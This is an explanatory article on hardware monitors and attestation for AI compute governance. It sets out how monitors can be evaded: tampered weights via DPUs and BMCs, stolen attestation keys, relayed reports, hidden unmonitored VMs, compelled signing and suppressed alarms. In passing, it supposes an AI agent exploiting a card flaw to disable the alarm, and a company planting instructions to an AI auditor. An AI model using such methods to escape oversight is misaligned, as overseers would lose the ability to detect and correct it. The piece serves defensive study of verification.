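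Scripps News, which carried CNN's story on the research, describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and vastly increased its estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a user with chest pain got advice from a model on the tampered hardware to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

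For the attack to work, the attacker generally had to be on a network with access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. It also took some technical skill, though AI agents can supply much of that. Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA platform but said the scenario could apply to other manufacturers' hardware.

NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed the hypothetical scenarios and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, partly supports the first point. He considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. But a familiar attack can still work on a server whose protections are off. Eclypsium said that how well the protections work depends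 on how operators configure and use them, and that NVIDIA's new safety platform offers more monitoring of agents.

The usual protection against this kind of attack is the IOMMU, although Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in a server's startup settings. Limits strict enough to protect the host from the card may also hide part of the host from a monitor like Argus, a point Jain and colleagues made about Copilot. If Argus's reads fail on a server with an AMD processor, NVIDIA's guide tells administrators to put the IOMMU into passthrough mode, which largely lifts its limits on the host's own devices. An IOMMU can in principle let a device read memory without writing to it, which would suit a monitor much better, but the card would still have to write incoming network data somewhere.

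The more a monitor can see and control, the more an attacker gains by taking it over. In Eclypsium's scenario, the attacker could also interfere with the component that is supposed to raise the alarm. An agent could do the same if it found a flaw in the card. Cyber Security News reports that in July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3 that a user with low privileges in a virtual machine could exploit, possibly to run their own code. An operator doesn't need such a flaw because it already has the card's passwords.

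Attackers can also get in through management controllers (BMCs). The security researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026 that could serve as an entry point for Eclypsium's attack. NVIDIA's security team examined a BMC that could rewrite its host's firmware settings, and confirmed in a test that it could disable Secure Boot, which is supposed to keep unsigned software from loading. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a widely used BMC product to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Cyber Security News reported that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

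Malicious code in this layer can be very hard to remove. Binarly, a firmware security company, disclosed two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let attackers install malicious firmware, and warned that it can survive the standard process of wiping a server and preparing it for a new user. Binarly sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but Eclypsium reported a similar problem in 2019. It found that malicious code in a BMC could persist from one cloud tenant to the next and survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

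After an attack that may have reached a server's firmware, the operator has to verify or replace that firmware as well as reinstall the software. Suppose an agent has used a stolen management password to reach the server's BMC. Erasing the disks and reinstalling everything would remove whatever the agent left in the operating system, but could leave an implant in the firmware. That implant might then tamper with the startup of the new system, including any software monitor on the host. The operator may have no reliable way to verify or replace the firmware from the machine itself.

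Many operators do not secure even the parts that are easier to secure. About 300 organisations owned the 2,000 servers that had exposed NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter to the internet, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. Yakir Kadkoda, a co-founder of Lava, said that cloud companies were adding capacity faster than they could secure it, and that their customers often did not know what they were inheriting. Leaving a monitor on default settings is risky when it has access to all of a server's memory, so a careless operator might be safer with a less powerful one.

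### Whom an unchecked monitor serves

For the regulator in the earlier example, a monitor that nobody outside the company checks adds little to the company's promise. If the monitor reports no forbidden training, the company may have kept its word, or it may have edited the policy, withheld the logs or used other servers. The same goes for a cloud customer who wants to be sure the provider's staff are not reading its data.

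The monitor is much more useful to operators who want to know what their own machines are doing. A company whose agents handle credentials and customer records has good reason to want an accurate report. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using NVIDIA's platform at its launch. A cloud provider that rents servers to strangers also benefits, because a tenant who controls the whole host still cannot reconfigure a well-secured card. An honest operator needs the same powers that make the monitor useless against a dishonest one, because someone has to install security updates, tighten rules after an incident and read the logs.

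## How can an outsider check that the right monitor is running?

A regulator could ask a company for its monitor's code, but the company might hand over the right program and run a different one. With attestation, the chip records what code it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the company's administrators cannot read, so the regulator can check the record remotely.

Companies already use attestation to support their privacy claims. WhatsApp runs AI features such as message summaries in TEEs on Meta's servers, and a user's phone checks the server's attestation before sending any messages. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could use nearly the same check to confirm that an AI service applies agreed safety filters or keeps agreed logs.

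### How a chip reports what it has loaded

The manufacturer fixes a unique secret in each chip at the factory. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes the process on the AMD server processors that WhatsApp uses. A small security processor on the chip combines the secret with the version numbers of its firmware to make a signing key. AMD certifies the matching public key, so a valid signature shows that the chip is genuine and which firmware version it is running.

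When a server starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. To measure a file is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip combines these hashes in a register that software can update only by this rule:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the next piece of software, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which they loaded. Software cannot set the register to a value it chooses, so a program that loads late cannot remove the trace of one that loaded earlier. AMD's design gets a similar result by having the security processor hash a virtual machine's starting memory. The software in that memory then checks each later stage against a hash it already contains.

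A regulator's computer could check such a server as follows:

1. It sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's software generates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. The security processor then signs a report that covers the random number, the measurement, the firmware versions and the new public key.
3. The regulator's computer checks the signature against the chip's certificate, then follows a chain of certificates back to an AMD root key that it already holds.
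4. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent and that the firmware is recent enough. It also compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, it uses the new public key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report. WhatsApp's system lacked this protection when the security company Trail of Bits audited it for Meta before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys. The attacker could then have run a fake server anywhere, and users' phones would have trusted it. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in every report.

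### One changed file

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses hashes below 1,000. Here H multiplies the old register value by 7, adds m and keeps the last three digits. The server loads its firmware, its kernel, a settings file and the monitor. In the right-hand column, the company has altered the settings file by adding its secret training program to the monitor's list of authorised software.

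| Software loaded | m | Register with approved settings | Register with altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 905 | 789 | 789 |
| Settings file | 238 (approved) or 540 (altered) | 761 | 63 |
| Monitor | 671 | 998 | 112 |

The monitor program is identical in both cases, but the regulator expects 998 and receives 112. The regulator can tell from the mismatch that something differs, but can't tell what it is.

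In the toy version, the company could hide the change by loading one more file with the hash 214, because 7 × 112 + 214 = 998. A real hash function prevents this. For SHA-256, a common standard with 256-bit results, nobody knows a much better way to find such a file than to try about 2^256 of them, which no computer could do.

### Accelerators and secrets

The processor's measurement does not cover the accelerators, but NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips have their own keys, certificates and measurements. In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine that handles the user's data requests a signed report from the accelerator and compares it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its firmware and drivers. The virtual machine shuts down if the check fails and otherwise sets up an encrypted connection to the accelerator. The phone can rely on this check because the processor's measurement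 covers the code that performs it.

The software that ran WhatsApp's language models did not check the accelerators' reports when Trail of Bits first examined it, and Meta added the check afterwards. The accelerators are also less protected. NVIDIA's Hopper chips do not encrypt their own memory or the direct links between them, according to Meta, although the newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

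An outsider should hold back anything secret until all these checks succeed. Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a cloud provider's server. It can send the encrypted weights and release the decryption key only after verifying the server's report. If it sent the key first, a server with altered software could decrypt and copy the weights before the company detected the alteration.

The software also has to enforce this order. In an early version of WhatsApp's system, the main service could start even if the program that verified certain files failed. Meta has since made the main service depend on the verification.

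A regulator could use the same arrangement to tie a model to its monitor. If a key server releases the decryption key for the weights only to machines with an approved measurement, nobody can run that encrypted copy without the monitor, though the company may have other copies.

### What a valid report proves

If every check succeeds, the outsider knows that a chip holding this key loaded this code, provided that nobody has extracted the key or compelled the vendor to certify a false one. The checks cover only one virtual machine, not whatever else the company runs.

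The signed report does not show that the monitor's code works properly. A monitor that ignores forbidden training gets as valid a signature as one that flags it, so somebody still has to read and test the code.

The code may also change after it is loaded. The measurement describes the machine at startup, and Gloria Z points out that an attacker who later takes over the kernel could change programs or settings. A new report would still contain the original measurement. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out software that an intruder could use, such as a command line or a program for installing packages. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, also measures a configuration file and the small program that runs first to enforce it. These precautions make a takeover less likely, but they do not help an outsider detect one.

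Finally, the measurement may leave out something that affects what the code does. Gloria Z thinks this may be the most likely way for such a system to fail, and the WhatsApp audit supports that view.

### Settings outside the measurement

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 issues, eight of them high severity, after 12 engineer-weeks of work. They assumed the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access to the servers.

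Some of the most serious flaws came from data that the server loaded without measuring it. One example was a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library of code into a program. A Meta engineer could have used it to load a malicious library that replaced the main service with an altered copy. That copy could have logged every message, and phones would still have received a valid attestation report.

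Another flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. The hypervisor, which Meta's staff control, supplies these tables to the virtual machine. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that described a fake device. When the virtual machine started, it ran the table's program, which wrote a value the researchers had chosen into the machine's protected memory without changing the measurement.

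A subtler flaw involved files that Meta keeps private, such as prompts and model weights. Meta hashed the contents of each folder's files in alphabetical order by filename, but did not hash the filenames. Suppose an auditor approves a folder with a prompt for long conversations followed by one for short conversations. An engineer could rename the files so that the system used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, without changing the folder's hash. Meta has not fixed this. It replied that these files cannot contain code that the server would run, and that its internal reviews make the attack harder.

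None of these attacks had to break the encryption or the hash function, and a user who saw only valid reports could not have discovered the flaws. The auditors found them because they had the source code and access to running machines. Meta fixed the environment variables and the ACPI tables before launch. Of the 28 issues, Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four; the other eight were of low or informational severity. The audit is good evidence that these flaws are fixed, but it lasted only four weeks, and Hess and colleagues warn against treating their list as complete.

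Trail of Bits concluded that a TEE must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile. This rule would be demanding for an AI monitor. A regulator relying on one with as many adjustable settings as NVIDIA's Argus would need a measurement that covered every setting.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

An expected measurement is useful only if the outsider knows what software produces it. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, with the same hash. An auditor who reads the source code then knows what the server loaded.

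Hess and colleagues described how an insider could exploit a build that outsiders cannot reproduce. In their scenario, an engineer alters the program that checks other startup files against their expected hashes, so that it compares only the first 4 of each hash's 32 bytes. The altered program works normally in tests, and Meta approves and publishes its measurement. But 4 bytes have only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values, so the engineer can generate malicious startup files until one matches, then load it under a valid report.

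Meta now builds the software automatically from recorded source code, which makes it harder for one engineer to slip in such a change. Outsiders still cannot reproduce the full result, so Hess and colleagues consider the issue only partly resolved. A common alternative is to have a service such as GitHub Actions build the software and certify what it built, but outsiders then have to trust that service.

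Public logs guard against a different trick, in which a company publishes a trustworthy version of its software but quietly sends selected users to a server running another. Meta has to submit the hash of each version to a log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and phones refuse to connect to a server whose software is not in the log. A special version for one target would therefore have to appear in the public log. Phones can also reject old software with known flaws, because log entries expire after a period that depends on the type of file and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

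Meta's system depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Some logs condense all their entries into a single hash, so anyone who kept an earlier hash can detect a deletion, but Meta uses a simpler log without this feature. Meta argues that cheating would require two companies to cooperate, and it plans to replace some of this trust with cryptographic checks.

A log entry also contains only a hash, so researchers need the software itself to find out what it does. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers, but may delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that other companies have not yet announced. Hess and colleagues call the resulting standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a time as long as someone is likely to discover it later. This is a reasonable deterrent for a company that would lose users if researchers caught it reading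 their messages. It would work less well for a regulator, because a forbidden training run might be over within 90 days.

### Monitoring within an agreed scope

The checks so far test whether a monitor looks at enough, but the people whose data it reads may also worry that it looks at too much. AI companies often monitor conversations using a model that compares them with a written description of what to flag. If someone replaced "bioweapon synthesis" in that description with "political affiliation", the same system would carry out political surveillance, and customers would have no way to tell.

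Some customers avoid this with a contract that forbids the company from keeping their data. The company can then check only one message at a time, so it may miss an attack that a user builds up over several harmless-looking requests.

A 2026 paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, proposes a compromise. The AI company and the customer sign a plan that fixes what the monitor may look for, and an open model carries out the plan inside a TEE. *Auditor in a box*, also from 2026, presents this as one use of a wider scheme in which an AI model in a TEE replaces a trusted human intermediary. It describes the monitoring in four steps:

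1. Both parties sign the plan. It lists the inputs, every prompt or piece of code that the TEE will run, and the outputs it may release.
2. The TEE generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. Only the same measured software on the same chip can recover the private key.
3. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version, which it cannot read.
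4. When the company wants to check for misuse, it submits a query. The TEE first checks the query against the plan. If the query is within the agreed scope, the TEE decrypts the conversations, runs the query and releases the agreed output. Otherwise it never runs the query.

In the prototype's main example, a user uploads her chats and a fictional AI company is allowed to ask what share of them concerns work. The TEE checks the question, classifies the chats and releases only total counts, after removing personal details and applying a minimum group size of three. To ask about her politics later, the company would need her to sign a new plan.

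*Auditor in a box* assumes two parties who distrust each other. Each may try to learn more than agreed or make the model deviate from the plan, but neither wants to be caught by the other, so both are covert adversaries. The scheme also assumes that the TEE's hardware is sound and that the model classifies ordinary inputs correctly. Because the model is open, both parties can inspect it, but either can also test inputs on its own copy until it finds text that misleads the model.

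As one defence, the TEE could choose at random among several approved models. Text that misleads only one of five models would fail four times out of five, and a party that fears exposure might not take that risk. Each side may also add a secret filter to detect manipulation, and the other side cannot practise against a filter it hasn't seen. The plan would let these filters only read the data and return a very small output, so that they could not leak it.

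### What the tests found

The prototype of *Auditor in a box* runs its example plans in a real TEE, and anyone can check the TEE's measurement against the published code. This shows that the parts work together, but there is little evidence yet that they are secure. Visitors to the demonstration can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no hostile party has seriously tried to break the prototype.

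In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety tests on Llama-3.1, an open model, inside a TEE. It can keep a model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the company.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a way for an outsider to ask questions about private files. An AI auditor reads the files and answers only true, false, unsure or error. The outsider's own AI agent breaks a broad question into many small ones and combines the answers into a verdict. Rowstron tested this on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When the code was paired with its own paper, 37 of the 42 verdicts were yes, and the other five seemed correct when a person checked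 them. When it was paired with a paper chosen at random from the other projects, every verdict was no.

Rowstron had the system audit its own code against a draft of the paper. The draft described limits on the number of questions, and the system found that the code did not yet contain them. This is more impressive than spotting a completely wrong paper, which is easy.

The auditor was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three further questions, such as whether the code was complete and of good quality, did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 verdicts on them (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron thought these were mostly borderline cases. A regulator should probably ask about specific facts, or repeat any question that calls for judgement.

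Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron only simulated the TEE, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. The results are therefore evidence of how well such an auditor can reason, but they don't test whether it can keep files secret. A smaller model inside the TEE would protect the files better but might answer less accurately.

### How well the limits protect the monitored party

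Both schemes limit what can leave the TEE. Rowstron suggests allowing about 40 questions per session. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a dishonest questioner could learn at most 80 bits per session. That is too little to recover a 256-bit cryptographic key, but four sessions would allow up to 320 bits, so the owner of the files has to limit the number of sessions too. *Auditor in a box* can restrict a run to a single bit. Ordinary fixed code enforces this limit, so it holds even if someone manipulates the model.

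These limits, like a daily cap on network traffic, do little to protect small secrets. For example, it takes only one bit to reveal whether a customer belongs to a particular political party. To keep that private, the TEE has to reject the question, and in the example plan a language model makes that decision. A company could look for wording that the model accepts as a question about weapons but that actually sorts customers by their politics. The customer's best protection is to insist on a narrow plan that includes the exact prompts.

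The monitored party also needs a way to contest false alarms. *Auditor in a box* lets it appeal by correcting an error in the data or proposing another question that would clear it. For example, the monitor might mistake a product's internal name for a reference to a public figure. The TEE evaluates the appeal under signed prompts, so neither side can use the appeal to extract additional information. A dishonest party could keep appealing until it succeeded, so a public ledger records every attempt, including failed ones.

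One reader of Gloria Z's article opposed any privacy-preserving monitoring, arguing that a government could easily turn it into ordinary surveillance. Another replied that people already tell AI companies personal things with much weaker protection. Both have a point. Requiring a second signature helps a customer who can refuse to sign, but it would protect nobody if the law obliged everyone to accept the government's plan. Citizens could still use attestation to check what the plan allowed, if the government published it.

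### Whether the monitor gets the right data

Attestation covers the code in the TEE but not the data the company gives it. In Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the company's servers normally handle each conversation in readable form before encrypting it. The customer can verify what the monitor does with the encrypted copy, but can't verify that the company kept no other copy. A regulator worries instead that the company may leave out the conversations or training records that matter most.

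A company that is under audit could also plant instructions to the auditor in its own files. Rowstron's scheme cannot prevent this, but it keeps evidence. The company has to commit to a hash of every file before the questions begin, so it cannot adapt a file to a question. Both sides then record each exchange with a rule like the one for the boot register:

H_i = H(H_{i−1} ‖ q_i ‖ a_i)

q_i is the auditor's request and a_i is the company's answer. Both sides sign the result, so the company cannot later deny having supplied a planted file. But the company keeps the full record, and the outsider would see it only if a contract or court required the company to produce it.

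*Auditor in a box* proposes sending people to deal with missing data. METR has already placed a researcher inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. An auditor with similar access could see how the company's systems fit together and decide what to ask, such as whether the company trains on its model's written reasoning. The auditor would then set up an automatic check in a TEE that releases perhaps one bit a week, and return periodically to confirm that the check was still connected to the systems the company really uses. Between visits, the weekly answer would be reliable only for the data the company chose to send.

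## How could a coerced host make a sound check give a false result?

Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators and has promised a regulator to limit the size of its models. The regulator's experts have read and tested the monitor's code, the measurement covers every setting, and the monitor sends a freshly signed report every hour from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Then the company's government secretly orders it to train a forbidden model and keep the regulator satisfied. The company's servers are now coerced hosts, whether or not its staff agree with the order.

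Even if the code and the cryptography were flawless, the regulator could still reach the wrong conclusion. A valid report is reassuring only if the chip's key is still secret, the report comes from the right machine, no unmonitored work runs beside the monitored work, nobody has forced the holders of the signing keys to misuse them, and the regulator reacts when reports stop. A coerced company can attack each of these assumptions separately.

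### Keys exposed by physical access

TEEs encrypt the data they store in the server's memory chips. On current server processors this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who observes the connection between the processor and the memory can recognise the repeats and sometimes infer the secret behind them. Intel's older TEEs for PCs varied the encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). They also protected only 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB on servers, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

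In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and then TEE.fail, which works on newer memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first of these two. The attacks affect three kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

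| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key (Intel) and of a program's signing key (AMD) |

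For the regulator, losing the attestation key is the worst of these results. A company with that key could sign a report that the approved monitor was running when no monitor was running. Chuang and colleagues took their key from an Intel machine that standard checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, so the regulator would have had no reason to reject a report signed with it. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an accelerator outside any TEE.

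The equipment is cheap enough for a hobbyist. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs physical access to the server's motherboard, which the company always has. KU Leuven's researchers suggest that maintenance staff or a state surveillance programme could provide access, and say that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

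The vendors do not dispute the results, but say that such attacks fall outside what their products are meant to protect against. Intel had published this limit in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for Battering RAM or WireTap. Its announcement about the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that position unchanged. AMD declined to release mitigations for either attack on its products, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

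Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors' limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider guards the building and has little reason to attack its customer. It is much less reasonable for the regulator, who suspects the party that guards the building.

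Guarding the building is not always enough. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version so that a key stolen from old firmware cannot sign for a newer one. But someone with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, so updating the firmware does not make that chip's reports trustworthy again. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another software flaw, in some newer processors, that a local administrator could use to compromise a protected virtual machine. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for this flaw.

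The most direct countermeasure is memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, but this requires new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing ones. Some recent Intel processors have an integrity mode that helps against the kind of tampering used in Battering RAM, but not against an attacker who only reads ciphertext. Vendors can sometimes mitigate attacks outside their stated scope. AMD did so in December 2025 for a different physical attack, which its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places outside the threat model.

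Until better processors are available, the relying party can try to keep the chips away from anyone with a motive to attack them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the audit machines. That seems practical for a few servers, but a company is unlikely to move 10,000 accelerators into someone else's building. A cloud provider under the same government as the company would also not be neutral.

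### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A company may not need to extract a key if it can get a machine running approved software to answer for one that isn't. Bryan Parno described this problem in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* in 2008, when many PCs already contained a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can sign measurements. A TPM's certificate proves that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer the TPM is in. Malicious software on one computer can therefore forward a user's questions to a second computer that is running approved software, and the second computer's TPM correctly reports this. The user then trusts the first computer because of the second one's answers. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

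Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in formal logic to find the mistake. The user knows that her computer is physically secure and accepts its claim that it contains a particular TPM, so she should trust the TPM and therefore the computer. But the TPM is in the attacker's machine, where it is open to physical attack, so she also should not trust it. The contradiction disappears only if she stops accepting the computer's claim about which TPM it contains.

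Disconnecting the computer from the network does not prevent this attack, because an attacker who has extracted the second TPM's key can store it on the first computer, which can then imitate that TPM without a connection. Timing the answers does not reveal a relay either. A TPM of the time took about half a second to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth almost four times, so a relayed answer would not arrive noticeably late.

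In the running example, the company could keep a few compliant servers to answer the regulator's requests and train the forbidden model on others. This would require control of the network between the servers, which the company has. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a modern version of this attack. They broke the attestation of the processor that was supposed to verify an NVIDIA attestation, then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

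Several recent proposals try to connect a report to a known machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In Sakurai's simpler design, the organisation that owns a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the relying party compares that number with the one in the attestation. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a similar signed statement of ownership for Intel's processors.

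These proposals would expose an impostor who passes off a machine in a garage as part of a cloud provider's data centre. They offer little protection against a coerced owner, who holds both the machine and the signing key. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by cheating, but a company ordered to cheat may have no choice.

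Ownership statements can also become outdated. In Intel's scheme, the expiry date is the only built-in limit on how long a statement stays valid, and the default lifetime is five years. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter periods, because a server that changes owners could keep its old owner's endorsement until the statement expires.

If a chip's owner may be coerced, someone else has to confirm where the chip is. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a joint registry of chips and their locations. Members may witness a machine in person, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai counts this effort as a disadvantage, but it would help a regulator because no owner could add a machine alone. The regulator could also send its own inspectors to record the identity of every chip, then accept reports only from chips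 on that list. Both the registry and the list would still depend on the chips' keys staying secret, since a key extracted from a listed chip could be used to sign reports anywhere.

### Unmonitored work beside the monitored work

An accurate list of chips does not show everything each chip is used for. Gloria Z points out that a server's hypervisor could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine alongside the one that sends accurate reports. The monitored virtual machine cannot inspect the second one because TEEs are isolated from each other. The company needs only its ordinary control of the hypervisor to do this. Every report the regulator receives would still be true, but the regulator would be wrong to assume that a report about one virtual machine covers the whole server.

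A small hidden share can be enough. If a fraction *s* of *N* chips secretly performs *r* operations a second each, the time needed to reach a total of *C* operations is:

t = C / (s × N × r)

Suppose the company hides 1% of its 10,000 chips, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. Together, those 100 chips perform 10^17 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z uses 10^24 because it is the strict limit in an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

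Real training does not keep chips at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days, which gives the regulator more time. But the company could hide more chips or use a bigger data centre. To rule out a full-speed run of 10^24 operations within a year, the regulator would have to detect any hidden share above about 0.3%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the threshold falls to 0.03%.

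The limit may also become too loose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest of those rates, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need a third as many next year, and the 100 hidden chips could train it in about 39 days. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on only a few, so a hidden 1% would be more than enough to run a forbidden model that already existed.

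To close this gap, the regulator has to account for the whole machine. One method is to measure the hypervisor as well as the virtual machine, as Rezabek and colleagues do in the version of their design for whole rented servers. The regulator could then require a hypervisor that starts only approved software.

Gloria Z also suggests random challenges. For example, the regulator could have a chip do a quick calculation that uses the weights of the model it is supposed to be running. If those weights were not in the chip's memory, it could not finish in time. This would catch a chip that had switched entirely to other work, but perhaps not one that kept the declared weights loaded and used its spare time for something else.

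The company might also overstate how much computation its declared work used, to hide that some chips were doing other work. An auditor can repeat a random sample of declared jobs. If 1% of the jobs were false, repeating 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Catching a company that overstated every job by 1% would be harder, since honest measurements may vary by that much. According to Gloria Z, verifying that declarations are complete is one of the hardest problems and has no settled solution.

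### When the signer has no choice

Signature checks protect a device from outsiders, but they rely on nobody being able to force the maker to sign. The best-known test of this was a 2016 case about a phone.

In December 2015, a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but did not have its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept only system software that Apple had signed. The order allowed Apple to restrict the software to that one phone.

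Apple opposed the order in court, arguing that the government had no authority to make it write and sign software that weakened its own security. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had accessed the phone's data, and it withdrew its demand. No appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in another case that February.

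The case showed that the US government would ask a court to compel a company to sign altered software, and that at least one judge would agree, but it did not settle whether courts have that power. Apple could contest the order in public, but a company under a secret order might be unable to warn anyone, and a company in a country without independent courts might have nowhere to appeal.

If a government compels the company that holds the signing key for an AI monitor's software, the company can produce an altered monitor with a valid signature. A regulator that checks only the signature would accept it, but one that compares the monitor's measurement with its own list of approved hashes would reject it.

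The chip vendor's keys are more dangerous. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip's key can, in principle, produce valid reports for any software without the chip. If a government compelled the vendor to certify a false key, the report could contain the hash the regulator expected. Gloria Z finds this dependence on a few hardware vendors the hardest part of TEEs to accept.

Apple later built a system that makes secret, targeted changes harder. Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's own device. Like WhatsApp's system, it relies on a public log of approved server software, which Apple can add to but cannot secretly edit. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so Apple cannot easily direct one person's requests to a particular server.

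If a court ordered Apple to alter its server software to read one suspect's requests, Apple would have to record the altered version in the log. Apple has promised to publish the software behind each log entry for researchers to inspect, so it would have difficulty obeying a secrecy order for long.

The design exposes changes to the software but does not prevent them, so a government willing to accept the publicity could order Apple to alter the software for everyone. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a state that controlled all of Apple could try to have it certify false servers. Apple has an outside observer monitor part of the certification process, which makes this harder to do unnoticed.

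A regulator can use the public log, but hiding who sent a request would not help because the regulator is already a known target. It would do better to approve each version before the company may run it, and to keep a copy of the log outside the coercing government's jurisdiction. Gloria Z suggests using more keys, so that several parties would have to cooperate to produce a false report.

### When the reports stop

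The company can also block a report instead of falsifying it. Suppose its monitor detects the forbidden training and prepares an alarm, but the company stops the message and blames a network fault. It only needs control of a cable or a log server to do this. The tactic works if the regulator takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

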